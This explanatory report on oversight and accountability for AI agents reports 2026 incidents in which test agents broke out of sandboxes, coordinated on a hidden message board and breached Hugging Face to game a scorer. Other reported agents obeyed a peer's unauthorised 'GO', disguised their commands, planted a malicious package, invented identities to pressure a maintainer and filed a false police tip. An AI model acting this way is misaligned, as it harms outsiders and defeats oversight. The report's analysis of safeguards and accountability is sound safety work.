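# Oversight and accountability for AI agents that act among other systems, people and institutions

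## Why an agent that deals with others needs more than its user's supervision

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that software runs in a loop so it can work through a task with little human input between steps. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some agents now buy goods or exchange messages with agents that other organisations run. Oversight of an agent means people can see what it does, judge it and intervene in time. Accountability means an identifiable person or organisation must explain the agent's conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. When an agent only drafts a letter for its user, the user can provide most of the supervision it needs. But when it places an order with another company, its mistakes can affect people who did not set the task and cannot see what it is doing.

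### The agent and the parties around it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, then begins again, so an agent can try a second approach when the first one fails. The model only produces output such as text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Further software, which Reid and colleagues call the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools, memory and services. The harness matters most for supervision because it sits between the model's output and the outside world, and software there can block, pause or record an action.

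Suppose a clinic uses a purchasing agent to keep its store cupboard full. The agent calculates from the stock count that the local anaesthetic will run out on Thursday. It sends an order to the usual supplier, reads that delivery takes eight days, and sends the order again marked "urgent". The supplier's own agent, which receives orders and allocates stock, accepts the urgent order, and the clinic's agent instructs the clinic's bank to pay. The supplier's agent fills the order from stock it had reserved for a dental practice, which has to send patients home the next morning.

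The developer is the company that built the clinic's agent. The clinic is the deployer, because it put the agent to work and decided which systems it could reach. It is also the principal, because the agent acts on its behalf. Different organisations can hold these two roles. If the clinic hired a purchasing service that ran the agent, the service would be the deployer and the clinic would still be the principal. The supplier, its agent and the bank are counterparties, the parties the clinic's agent deals with. The dental practice and its patients are affected outsiders. They are neither the agent's principal nor its chosen counterparty, and they may not know that it exists. If the supplier bought its agent from another developer, five organisations had a part in one order of anaesthetic, not counting the dental practice.

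Much of this already exists, though in separate systems. Reid and colleagues describe Pactum, a company whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits set in advance. They also cite Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. Pactum's agents still negotiate with human suppliers, but Reid and colleagues expect agents on both sides in the near term. They spoke with a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found few organisations that deliberately connect agents to one another.

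### Oversight and accountability are separate things

Oversight requires someone to see the agent's activity, understand it, and have the power to intervene, and each of these can fail separately. A reviewer who can approve orders but cannot halt the agent or cancel what it has sent lacks the power to intervene, even though they can see and understand its activity.

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the actor's principal, so a body with no tie to the clinic could still call the clinic to account on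 an outsider's behalf. The consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility, in Bovens's view, the actor is just providing information.

The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing information does not amount to accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Orders, budgets and laws control conduct, but they do not amount to accountability either unless someone has to explain that conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. An injured outsider needs the mechanism, because a company's reputation for being responsible does little for them.

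Bovens was writing about officials and public bodies, and software fits poorly in the role of the actor. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, and that nobody can meaningfully sanction it. A person or organisation therefore has to take that role. Reid and colleagues propose that each agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

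Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. Suppose the clinic's manager watches every order on a live screen and can cancel any of them. If the manager owes the dental practice no explanation, and no court, regulator or trade body can demand one, the clinic is not accountable to the practice. Conversely, a contract might make the clinic answer to the supplier for everything its agent orders, with an arbitrator to hear disputes and award damages, while the agent runs all night with nobody watching. The clinic is then accountable, but only after the harm is done. The two do affect each other, since, as Bovens notes, actors who expect a forum's judgement often adjust their behaviour beforehand. A clinic that expects to pay for its agent's errors has a reason to watch it, but may still fail to do so.

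### Where the user's supervision runs out

The clinic's manager sees an order on the screen for the right product at the right price, with a good delivery date, but nothing about the dental practice. The manager also has little reason to look further, because the clinic got its anaesthetic. The plainest reason the user's supervision falls short is that the people harmed can neither see the agent nor stop it, while the person who can do both may gain from the harm. Reid and colleagues find the same pattern when selling agents drift into matching each other's high prices, where the companies deploying them usually profit at their customers' expense. Discovering the harm later does not help much, because once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, its deployer cannot undo it alone. The deployer depends on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which work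 at human speed. In several incidents of 2026, agents reached organisations that had no part in the task.

If the practice does find out and wants to know who is responsible, it faces what Bovens, following the political scientist Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands. Outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed what to an outcome, so they don't know whom to call to account. Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with this. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or start with the person at the top and leave superiors to deal with those below them. It can also treat any member as answerable for everything, which he thinks is rarely fair. Finally, it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is fairer but much harder to establish.

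These strategies work best when everyone involved belongs to one organisation. The clinic's case involved three, with no single superior over them all. The developer built an agent that resends orders when delivery is slow, the clinic told it never to let stock run out, and the supplier let urgent orders take reserved stock. A whole organisation can still be held to account, but someone has to establish which one. Responsibility is hard to trace even for a single agent's behaviour. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what can shape it: the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model generated earlier, and the effects of tools, other agents and the environment. Users, developers, deployers and third parties each lack complete control over the result.

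In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does something its manufacturer could not foresee, so that blaming the manufacturer seems unfair and there is nobody else to blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous agents responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. How serious the gap is depends on what one wants from responsibility. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm through systems of several agents, reports that later work divided the gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If the aim is to find a culpable person, the gap may be real and permanent. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires only that some party explain what happened and face possible consequences, and a rule can name that party before anything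 goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching accountability to roles agreed in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. Such a rule narrows the practical gap but does not settle whether it is fair to the party it names.

An agent can also act too quickly for its user to intervene. The order, the reallocation and the payment could all go through before the manager opens the notification. Requiring approval in advance would help, but a reviewer who faces a long queue of requests tends to start approving by reflex. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agent failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene. The problem is worse when many users run copies of the same agent. If three hundred clinics use the same purchasing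 agent, all three hundred may mark their orders urgent in the same week of shortage. Each manager would see only one sensible order, while the supplier's agent would receive hundreds of urgent ones.

The last reason is that agents can each work as intended and still produce a bad result together, a problem that better supervision of each agent does not remove. In the anaesthetic order, the clinic's side used "urgent" to mean that stock would run out before an ordinary delivery arrived, which was true. The supplier's side took it to mean that a patient was at risk, and its agent gave such orders priority, as its deployer wanted. Neither agent malfunctioned, and a careful supervisor on either side could have checked and approved every step. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue that agents which each behave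 as intended can still produce unwanted behaviour when they interact at scale, so making individual agents safer is not enough. They add that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents against one another. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed shared testing grounds for agents from several organisations as an open problem.

A human buyer might have made the same mistake, and clinics have long answered for their buyers without special arrangements. Reid and colleagues say that organisations can extend familiar practices to agents: giving each role only the permissions it needs, stopping one actor from both initiating and approving an important action, keeping records, and checking suppliers. But those practices assume that a manager can follow the buyer's pace, that the buyer has a job to lose, and that one buyer's misunderstanding is not repeated across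 three hundred identical copies. Organisations need new arrangements where these assumptions fail for agents, but it would be a mistake to rebuild everything else.

### Three governance tiers

How much a deployer can do alone depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents that interact. The tier depends on where the deployer chooses to run the agent, whatever the model's abilities. The scheme is a way of sorting cases rather than a finding from data, and it is useful because it shows a deployer which controls are out of its reach.

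Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. The clinic might run one agent that counts stock, another that drafts orders and a third that checks invoices, while a person at the supplier takes the orders by telephone. The clinic can set every permission, log every message between the agents, test all three together and shut them all down. If an outside company runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat that company and the clinic as jointly deploying the agent. The clinic's reviewers can still fall behind, and agents that are harmless alone can still cause problems together, but the clinic can fix these problems without another organisation's consent. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation can leave this tier without noticing, as the clinic might if the supplier replaced the person on the telephone with an agent without telling the clinic.

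Federated governance covers organisations that accept common rules while each governs its own agents. The clinic and the supplier might join a marketplace for medical goods or sign a standing agreement. An agreement layer binds them to terms on, for example, conduct, disputes and liability. An infrastructure layer provides shared services such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The clinic still controls its own agent, but it cannot on its own inspect the supplier's agent, combine the supplier's records with its own, test the two agents together, take back an order the supplier has accepted, or see a market-wide pattern such as three hundred urgent orders. For these it needs the framework to provide an agreed meaning for "urgent", a cancellation period, joint tests and a monitor that covers all participants. Such a framework primarily protects its members. If the dental practice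 belongs to the marketplace, it may be able to use the dispute process, but its patients probably cannot.

In open environments no common authority exists. Suppose the shortage continues, and the clinic's agent searches the web and finds a seller that nobody has vouched for. The clinic may be unable to learn who is behind the seller, or even whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Nobody can compel such a seller to identify itself, and no operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. A deployer can restrict its agent to a narrow set of harmless actions, or have it rely on voluntary standards for identity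 and reputation, though Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for these standards as largely immature. The clinic can also stay out of open environments without anyone's agreement and let its agent buy only from approved suppliers.

A single purchase can fall into more than one tier, because the tier depends on which two parties are dealing with each other. For example, the clinic's agent might use a bank, under detailed common rules, to pay a seller the clinic knows nothing about.

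### What an injured outsider would ask

The dental practice has an empty shelf and a notice of late delivery, and it needs answers to five questions before it can get a remedy.

1. What acted? The practice cannot tell from the notice whether a warehouse clerk, the supplier's agent or somebody else's agent moved its stock.
2. For whom did it act? An account name leads nowhere unless a record connects the agent to a principal, and the connection breaks easily when several people or programs share one account.
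3. With what permission? The clinic may have authorised purchases of anaesthetic up to a certain sum without ever deciding whether its agent could claim priority over other customers.
4. Who could have stopped it? The clinic could have held the order before it went out, the supplier could have refused to release reserved stock, and the bank could have delayed the payment. Each had a different moment in which to act, and none had the whole picture.
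5. Who will put it right? Somebody has to find replacement stock, pay for the lost day if payment is due, and change the agents or the rules so that the same thing does not happen next week.

The supplier's contract with the practice at least obliges it to answer. The clinic has no such contract, so it can decline to answer any of the five unless the law or a shared set of rules provides a forum.

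## Incidents in which agents reached people and organisations outside the task

The dental practice is invented, but in 2026 several real organisations were in the same position. An agent they had not asked for had entered their systems or filled in their forms, and they often could not name its owner.

Most of these agents were being tested. Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations to measure what it can do, including how well it can break into computers. Testers often switch off the released product's filters to see the model's full ability. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must retrieve a piece of secret text (the flag) from a target machine. The target should be fictional, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) should keep the agent away from real machines. Whoever runs the test is both deployer and principal, and everyone outside the sandbox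 is an affected outsider.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

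OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to AI agents attempting ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking exercises. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access and intended them to work separately, but they exploited flaws in an internal service that their sandboxes shared to leave one another messages and reach the internet. On 9 July, an agent broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. On 11 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

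METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. So they searched Hugging Face for clues that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the intrusion gained the agents nothing.

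Agents also took orders from one another. In an exchange that OpenAI quotes, one agent concluded in its written reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authority, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, treating the message as authorisation even though the sender had no authority to give. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this did not contain the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in.

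OpenAI had chances to stop the agents before the breach. In late May, about six weeks earlier, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service and OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI also was not running its monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

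Both that estimate and the account of the missed warnings come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues provide a second source on what the agents did, but their review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, took no payment and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also found that agents had disguised some of their own commands, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so even the raw record of the attack is not entirely reliable.

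### Tests with a live connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, so the agents could reach real organisations without breaking out of the test environment.

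Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although the company was not part of the exercise.

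In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had false information about where they were. It withdrew that assessment in September, and now says that Claude's reasoning leaned towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make the real setting clearer. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate prompt might therefore not have been enough to prevent the incidents. Anthropic believes that a closed connection would have prevented them, whatever the model concluded about its surroundings.

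The September assessment also disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January. The July search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Most of these actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several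 identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

Google and Meta have had cases too, though the accounts are much less detailed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. Neither article explains who noticed or which safeguard was missing, so the two cases show little except that more developers have had such incidents.

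Several of the tests had no legitimate solution, or none that the agent could find. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that nothing within the rules would work. Anthropic's January case began after the model had been unable to abort its task. Impossible tasks do not fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. But deployers outside laboratories also set impossible tasks, as the clinic does when it tells its agent to obtain anaesthetic by Thursday and no supplier has any.

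### Government websites and a case from ordinary use

On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The prime minister confirmed the access that month, and a government review later found that the agent had seen no sensitive personal data (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

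On 18 July, a month after the Medicare access, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the agent claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The police system marked the tip as spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and no investigator received it.

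A list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its writer thought of. Anthropic had forbidden the agent to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, type in personal details or make destructive submissions, but it had not told the agent to leave forms alone. The clinic also gave no instruction about claiming priority.

Anthropic disclosed other cases at the same time. Its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. In two cases models obtained public data without paying the usual fee, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* reports, and in another a model used a flaw in a university's public tool. Anthropic notified the affected agencies but did not name them publicly.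 Southern's (2026) *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that some of these cases arose in the company's internal use of Claude, outside any test. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In February 2026 an agent in ordinary use, not run by a laboratory, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who maintains open-source software, after he turned down code it had submitted. Shambaugh could read everything the agent had written about him, but the person responsible for it was hard to find. In its own case, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for five days, until the answer came from a company that had a security team and a record of its agents' activity. Someone who runs an agent from a personal account may have neither, and can stay silent.

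### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table measures each delay from the agent's first known contact with the outsider. The last column lists the missing steps that mattered most: limiting what the agent could reach, giving it an identity that could be traced to someone responsible, keeping a record and reviewing it, stopping the agent once signs of trouble appeared, or promptly telling the people affected.

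| Case | Who noticed | Time until the developer or tester knew | Time until the outsider heard from them | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 8 days to the first alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 10 days | Stop, after the signs in May; identity |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 10 September | At most 84 days | 84 days | Notice |
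| Anthropic's three July cases, earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | Roughly three months or more for the earliest | Three days after discovery; one victim still out of reach on 30 July | Limit; record |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January | Anthropic, August | About seven months | By September | Limit; record |
| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July; a maintainer who refused the code | At most three days | Before AISI published its report | Limit |
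| False tip in Philadelphia, 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 72 days | 81 days | Limit; notice |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh, February | Shambaugh | Unknown | Unknown | Identity |

AISI was the quickest of the testers. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran, and AISI found the problem through general network monitoring after the agent had been working for up to three days.

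TechRadar sets three delays side by side: 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 for Medicare and about four months for Google. These delays measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies by speed. The 72 days run from the tip to Anthropic's discovery of it, and the police were notified nine days later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates from the police statement, 28 September for the discovery and 7 October for the notice. The 84 days match the Medicare dates, but they end with notice to the government and include however long OpenAI took to find the access. The four months end when Google confirmed the breach, and TechRadar gives no date on which Google discovered it or told the three companies.

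These cases do support the article's practical point that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Under that limit, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to examine their logs of the incident when they heard about it, and the Australian government six. Whoever Claude reached in January would have had no logs of it left.

In the incidents where the dates separate detection from reporting, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine to report it. In the July case, it took months to find the earliest intrusion and three days to send notices. Compulsory reporting may not shorten the delay in detection because, as The Next Web points out, reporting duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act begin only when a company knows about an incident. The police would have heard about the false tip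 roughly a week earlier under a strict deadline, and might have heard two months earlier if the transcripts had been reviewed more closely.

The outsiders could rarely have shortened the wait themselves. Hugging Face caught the intruders, but the two companies Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. The Philadelphia police stopped the tip but had no reason to think a machine had written it.

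### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Two of the testers also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and its numbers imply 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 alone. Anthropic's July review found six runs that went wrong among 141,006, a rate nearly two thousand times lower than AISI's overall figure. The gap is largely because AISI repeated one difficult challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic included every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained access. Anthropic's search also missed at least one case. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often the clinic's agent would misbehave, and no comparable count exists for agents in ordinary use.

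Collections of incidents have a different problem because their totals depend on who has looked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception, and METR adds more as it finds them. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four developers between July and October, and believes the real number is over 80. Anthropic has disclosed a great deal partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a developer that never searches has nothing to report. Companies also largely decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, although a spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, called disclosure "not optional" after the Philadelphia case. The Next Web reports that researchers found OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

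METR includes only cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. The anaesthetic order would not qualify, because the clinic's agent did what the clinic wanted. A catalogue built on that definition cannot show how often agents harm outsiders while serving their principals well.

Most of the hacking cases probably overstate the danger from released products. OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions around ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three cases it disclosed in July. It also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the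 setting was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do to a real target. The Philadelphia tip is harder to dismiss because it came from a model filling in web pages, outside any hacking exercise, under the sort of instructions that any deployer might write.

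## How safety built into the design differs from safeguards added afterwards

Safety by design means choosing an agent's structure, access and interfaces so that a class of harm is impossible or bounded whatever the model outputs. An added-on safeguard is a filter, instruction or check on a system whose structure already permits the harm. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was an added-on safeguard, and it did not prevent the false murder tip in Philadelphia. The company later cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This was safety by design, because an agent without a connection cannot send the police anything, even if no rule forbids it.

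Safety built into the design differs from safeguards added afterwards in what the protection depends on. The list depended on its author's foresight and the model's obedience, whereas the cut connection depends on neither. The difference is not simply one of timing, since Anthropic made the safer change late. Timing still matters, because some structures become very hard to change once other organisations rely on them.

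### Chemical plants, computers and whole systems

In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, formed a cloud of vapour that exploded. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such stocks were large because each pass through the process converted little of the raw material, so the plant had to keep recirculating the rest. Designers usually identified the hazards in a plant and then added protective equipment to control them. Kletz wanted them to avoid the hazards instead, by using less of a dangerous material, replacing it, keeping it in a less hazardous form or removing the operation that needed it. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* traces the first clear account of the idea to his 1978 lecture, "What You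 Don't Have Can't Leak".

The methyl isocyanate leak at Bhopal in 1984 is the best-known example used to argue for building safety into the design. The plant stored this toxic chemical between two stages of production for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the tank could release a hundred tons, but if the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Many companies cut their stocks of such chemicals soon afterwards.

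Kletz also separated three kinds of protection against fire. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive because it needs no switch, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn is inherently safer than either. Workplace safety agencies use a similar ranking, the hierarchy of controls. It puts eliminating a hazard first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as machine guards, then rules and training, and then personal protective equipment. Measures lower down depend more on people doing the right thing at the right moment. An instruction to an agent belongs near the bottom, with the rules and training.

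Computer scientists reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. One was least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access its job requires. Another was fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. The reasoning closely fits the Philadelphia case. A mistake in a list of permitted actions makes the system refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows something the system should have refused, and perhaps nobody notices.

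A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Under least common mechanism, users should share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share may become a channel between them. The service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared before the Hugging Face intrusion became such a channel. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become standard in security practice, but complete mediation and simplicity had not caught on. This is a problem for anyone who runs agents, because a limit on access does little if some of the agent's actions bypass the check.

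Both traditions can be read as advice about parts, such as using a smaller tank or granting a narrower permission. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, works on whole systems. Her field, system safety, began with the American missile programmes of the 1950s, as she recounts in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her central claim: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Accidents can happen even when every component works, if the components interact badly. The anaesthetic order was an accident of this kind, and a better model on either side might not have prevented it.

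In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad urged manufacturers to make their software "secure by design", so that customers do not carry most of the burden of security. For instance, they recommended programming languages that prevent whole classes of memory error, which developers would otherwise have to patch one by one. In 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published secure-by-design principles for AI agents.

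### The worst-output test

One of Kletz's examples suggests that built-in safety and added safeguards differ in whether the engineer needs to know how the equipment might fail. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid, but a faulty controller may add too much. If they use carbon dioxide instead, the controller cannot overdose the water, however it fails, because the excess does not dissolve.

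For agents, the same question is whether the protection still holds if the model outputs the worst possible action. For example, the clinic's purchasing agent might tell the bank to send the clinic's entire balance to a stranger, either because the model misread an invoice or because the invoice contained a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction.

An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "pay only approved suppliers", fails the test because the test starts from a case in which the model has already produced a harmful action despite the instruction. Refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline harmful requests, makes such actions rarer but fails for the same reason. An output filter, a second program that checks whether each proposed action is harmful, does stand between the model and the bank. But it protects the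 clinic only if it detects the harmful action, and the worst possible output is one that it does not detect.

Removing an agent's access protects against harm whatever the agent outputs. If a clinic's agent has no credentials for the clinic's account and can only draft payments for a clerk to make, its output can't move money by itself. The clerk might still approve a bad draft, but that is a weakness in the human check. A spending cap also works if the bank enforces it, though with a cap of 5,000 dollars a day, a stranger who manipulates the agent can still get 5,000 dollars a day until someone notices. If the agent can log in to the bank and raise the cap, the cap protects the clinic no better than an instruction to the agent would.

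Some checks on output also pass this test. The clinic could add a rule to the harness that rejects any payment to an account not on a list the clinic keeps. Applying this rule does not require judging whether a payment is harmful, so persuasive wording cannot defeat it. The clinic can add the rule to a finished agent, much as chemical companies can apply inherently safer design to existing plants.

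The boundary must also hold when the model outputs commands that probe the cap, the harness and the software underneath. OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to contain the agents whatever the models did, but they failed because of flaws in the shared service. A design that meets this requirement on paper may therefore fail in use.

Passing the test also shows only that the design prevents the harm someone had in mind. An agent might do the most harm by failing to act. A spending cap does not help a clinic whose agent never orders the anaesthetic, so the clinic also needs a low-stock alarm that works without the agent. The urgent order that emptied the dental practice's shelf was within any sensible cap and went to an approved supplier. The supplier could have prevented this by design if it had made reserved stock unavailable to its own agent, although a real emergency would then require a telephone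 call.

### Whether training counts as design

Authors differ on whether training counts as design or as an added safeguard. A developer might argue that it is fully design, because it determines what the model is like. The main 2026 Singapore Consensus report, which sets out research priorities for AI safety, puts the filtering of training data under design and implementation. For Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), the classification depends on the stage of training. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their article from a three-day workshop of 30 experts, describes refusal training and similar methods as safeguards that developers layer onto abilities the model already has, and warns that these safeguards are brittle when safety goals conflict with those abilities. Jenkins and colleagues would build in values and accountability at every stage, from the choice of data to monitoring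 after release. In Leveson's view, the model is one component of the system, so even excellent training could not make the whole system safe.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Training is part of designing the model, and it can greatly reduce how often the agent attempts something harmful. But it does not limit the damage when an attempt occurs, which the worst-output test is meant to assess. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is the closest training comes to Kletz's principle. That may reduce risks involving weapons, but an agent needs no special knowledge to send money to the wrong account. Jenkins and colleagues add that the same knowledge can be useful or harmful depending on the task and the people affected. They suggest small models for narrow tasks, because it is easier to specify and test what such a model may do.

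Training also covers harms that permissions cannot describe, such as an agent's lies to a software maintainer in AISI's tests. A deployer can stop an agent from messaging strangers, but once it allows those messages, only the model's dispositions and the filters discourage lying. Jenkins and colleagues point out that even values present throughout the system remain open to attack, because an adversary can target the part of the agent that monitors its conduct.

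### What a one per cent miss rate adds up to

A filter that catches 99% of harmful attempts sounds nearly complete. Let p be the chance that it misses a single attempt, here 0.01. The chance that it catches the attempt is 1 − p, and the chance that it catches n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one miss is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

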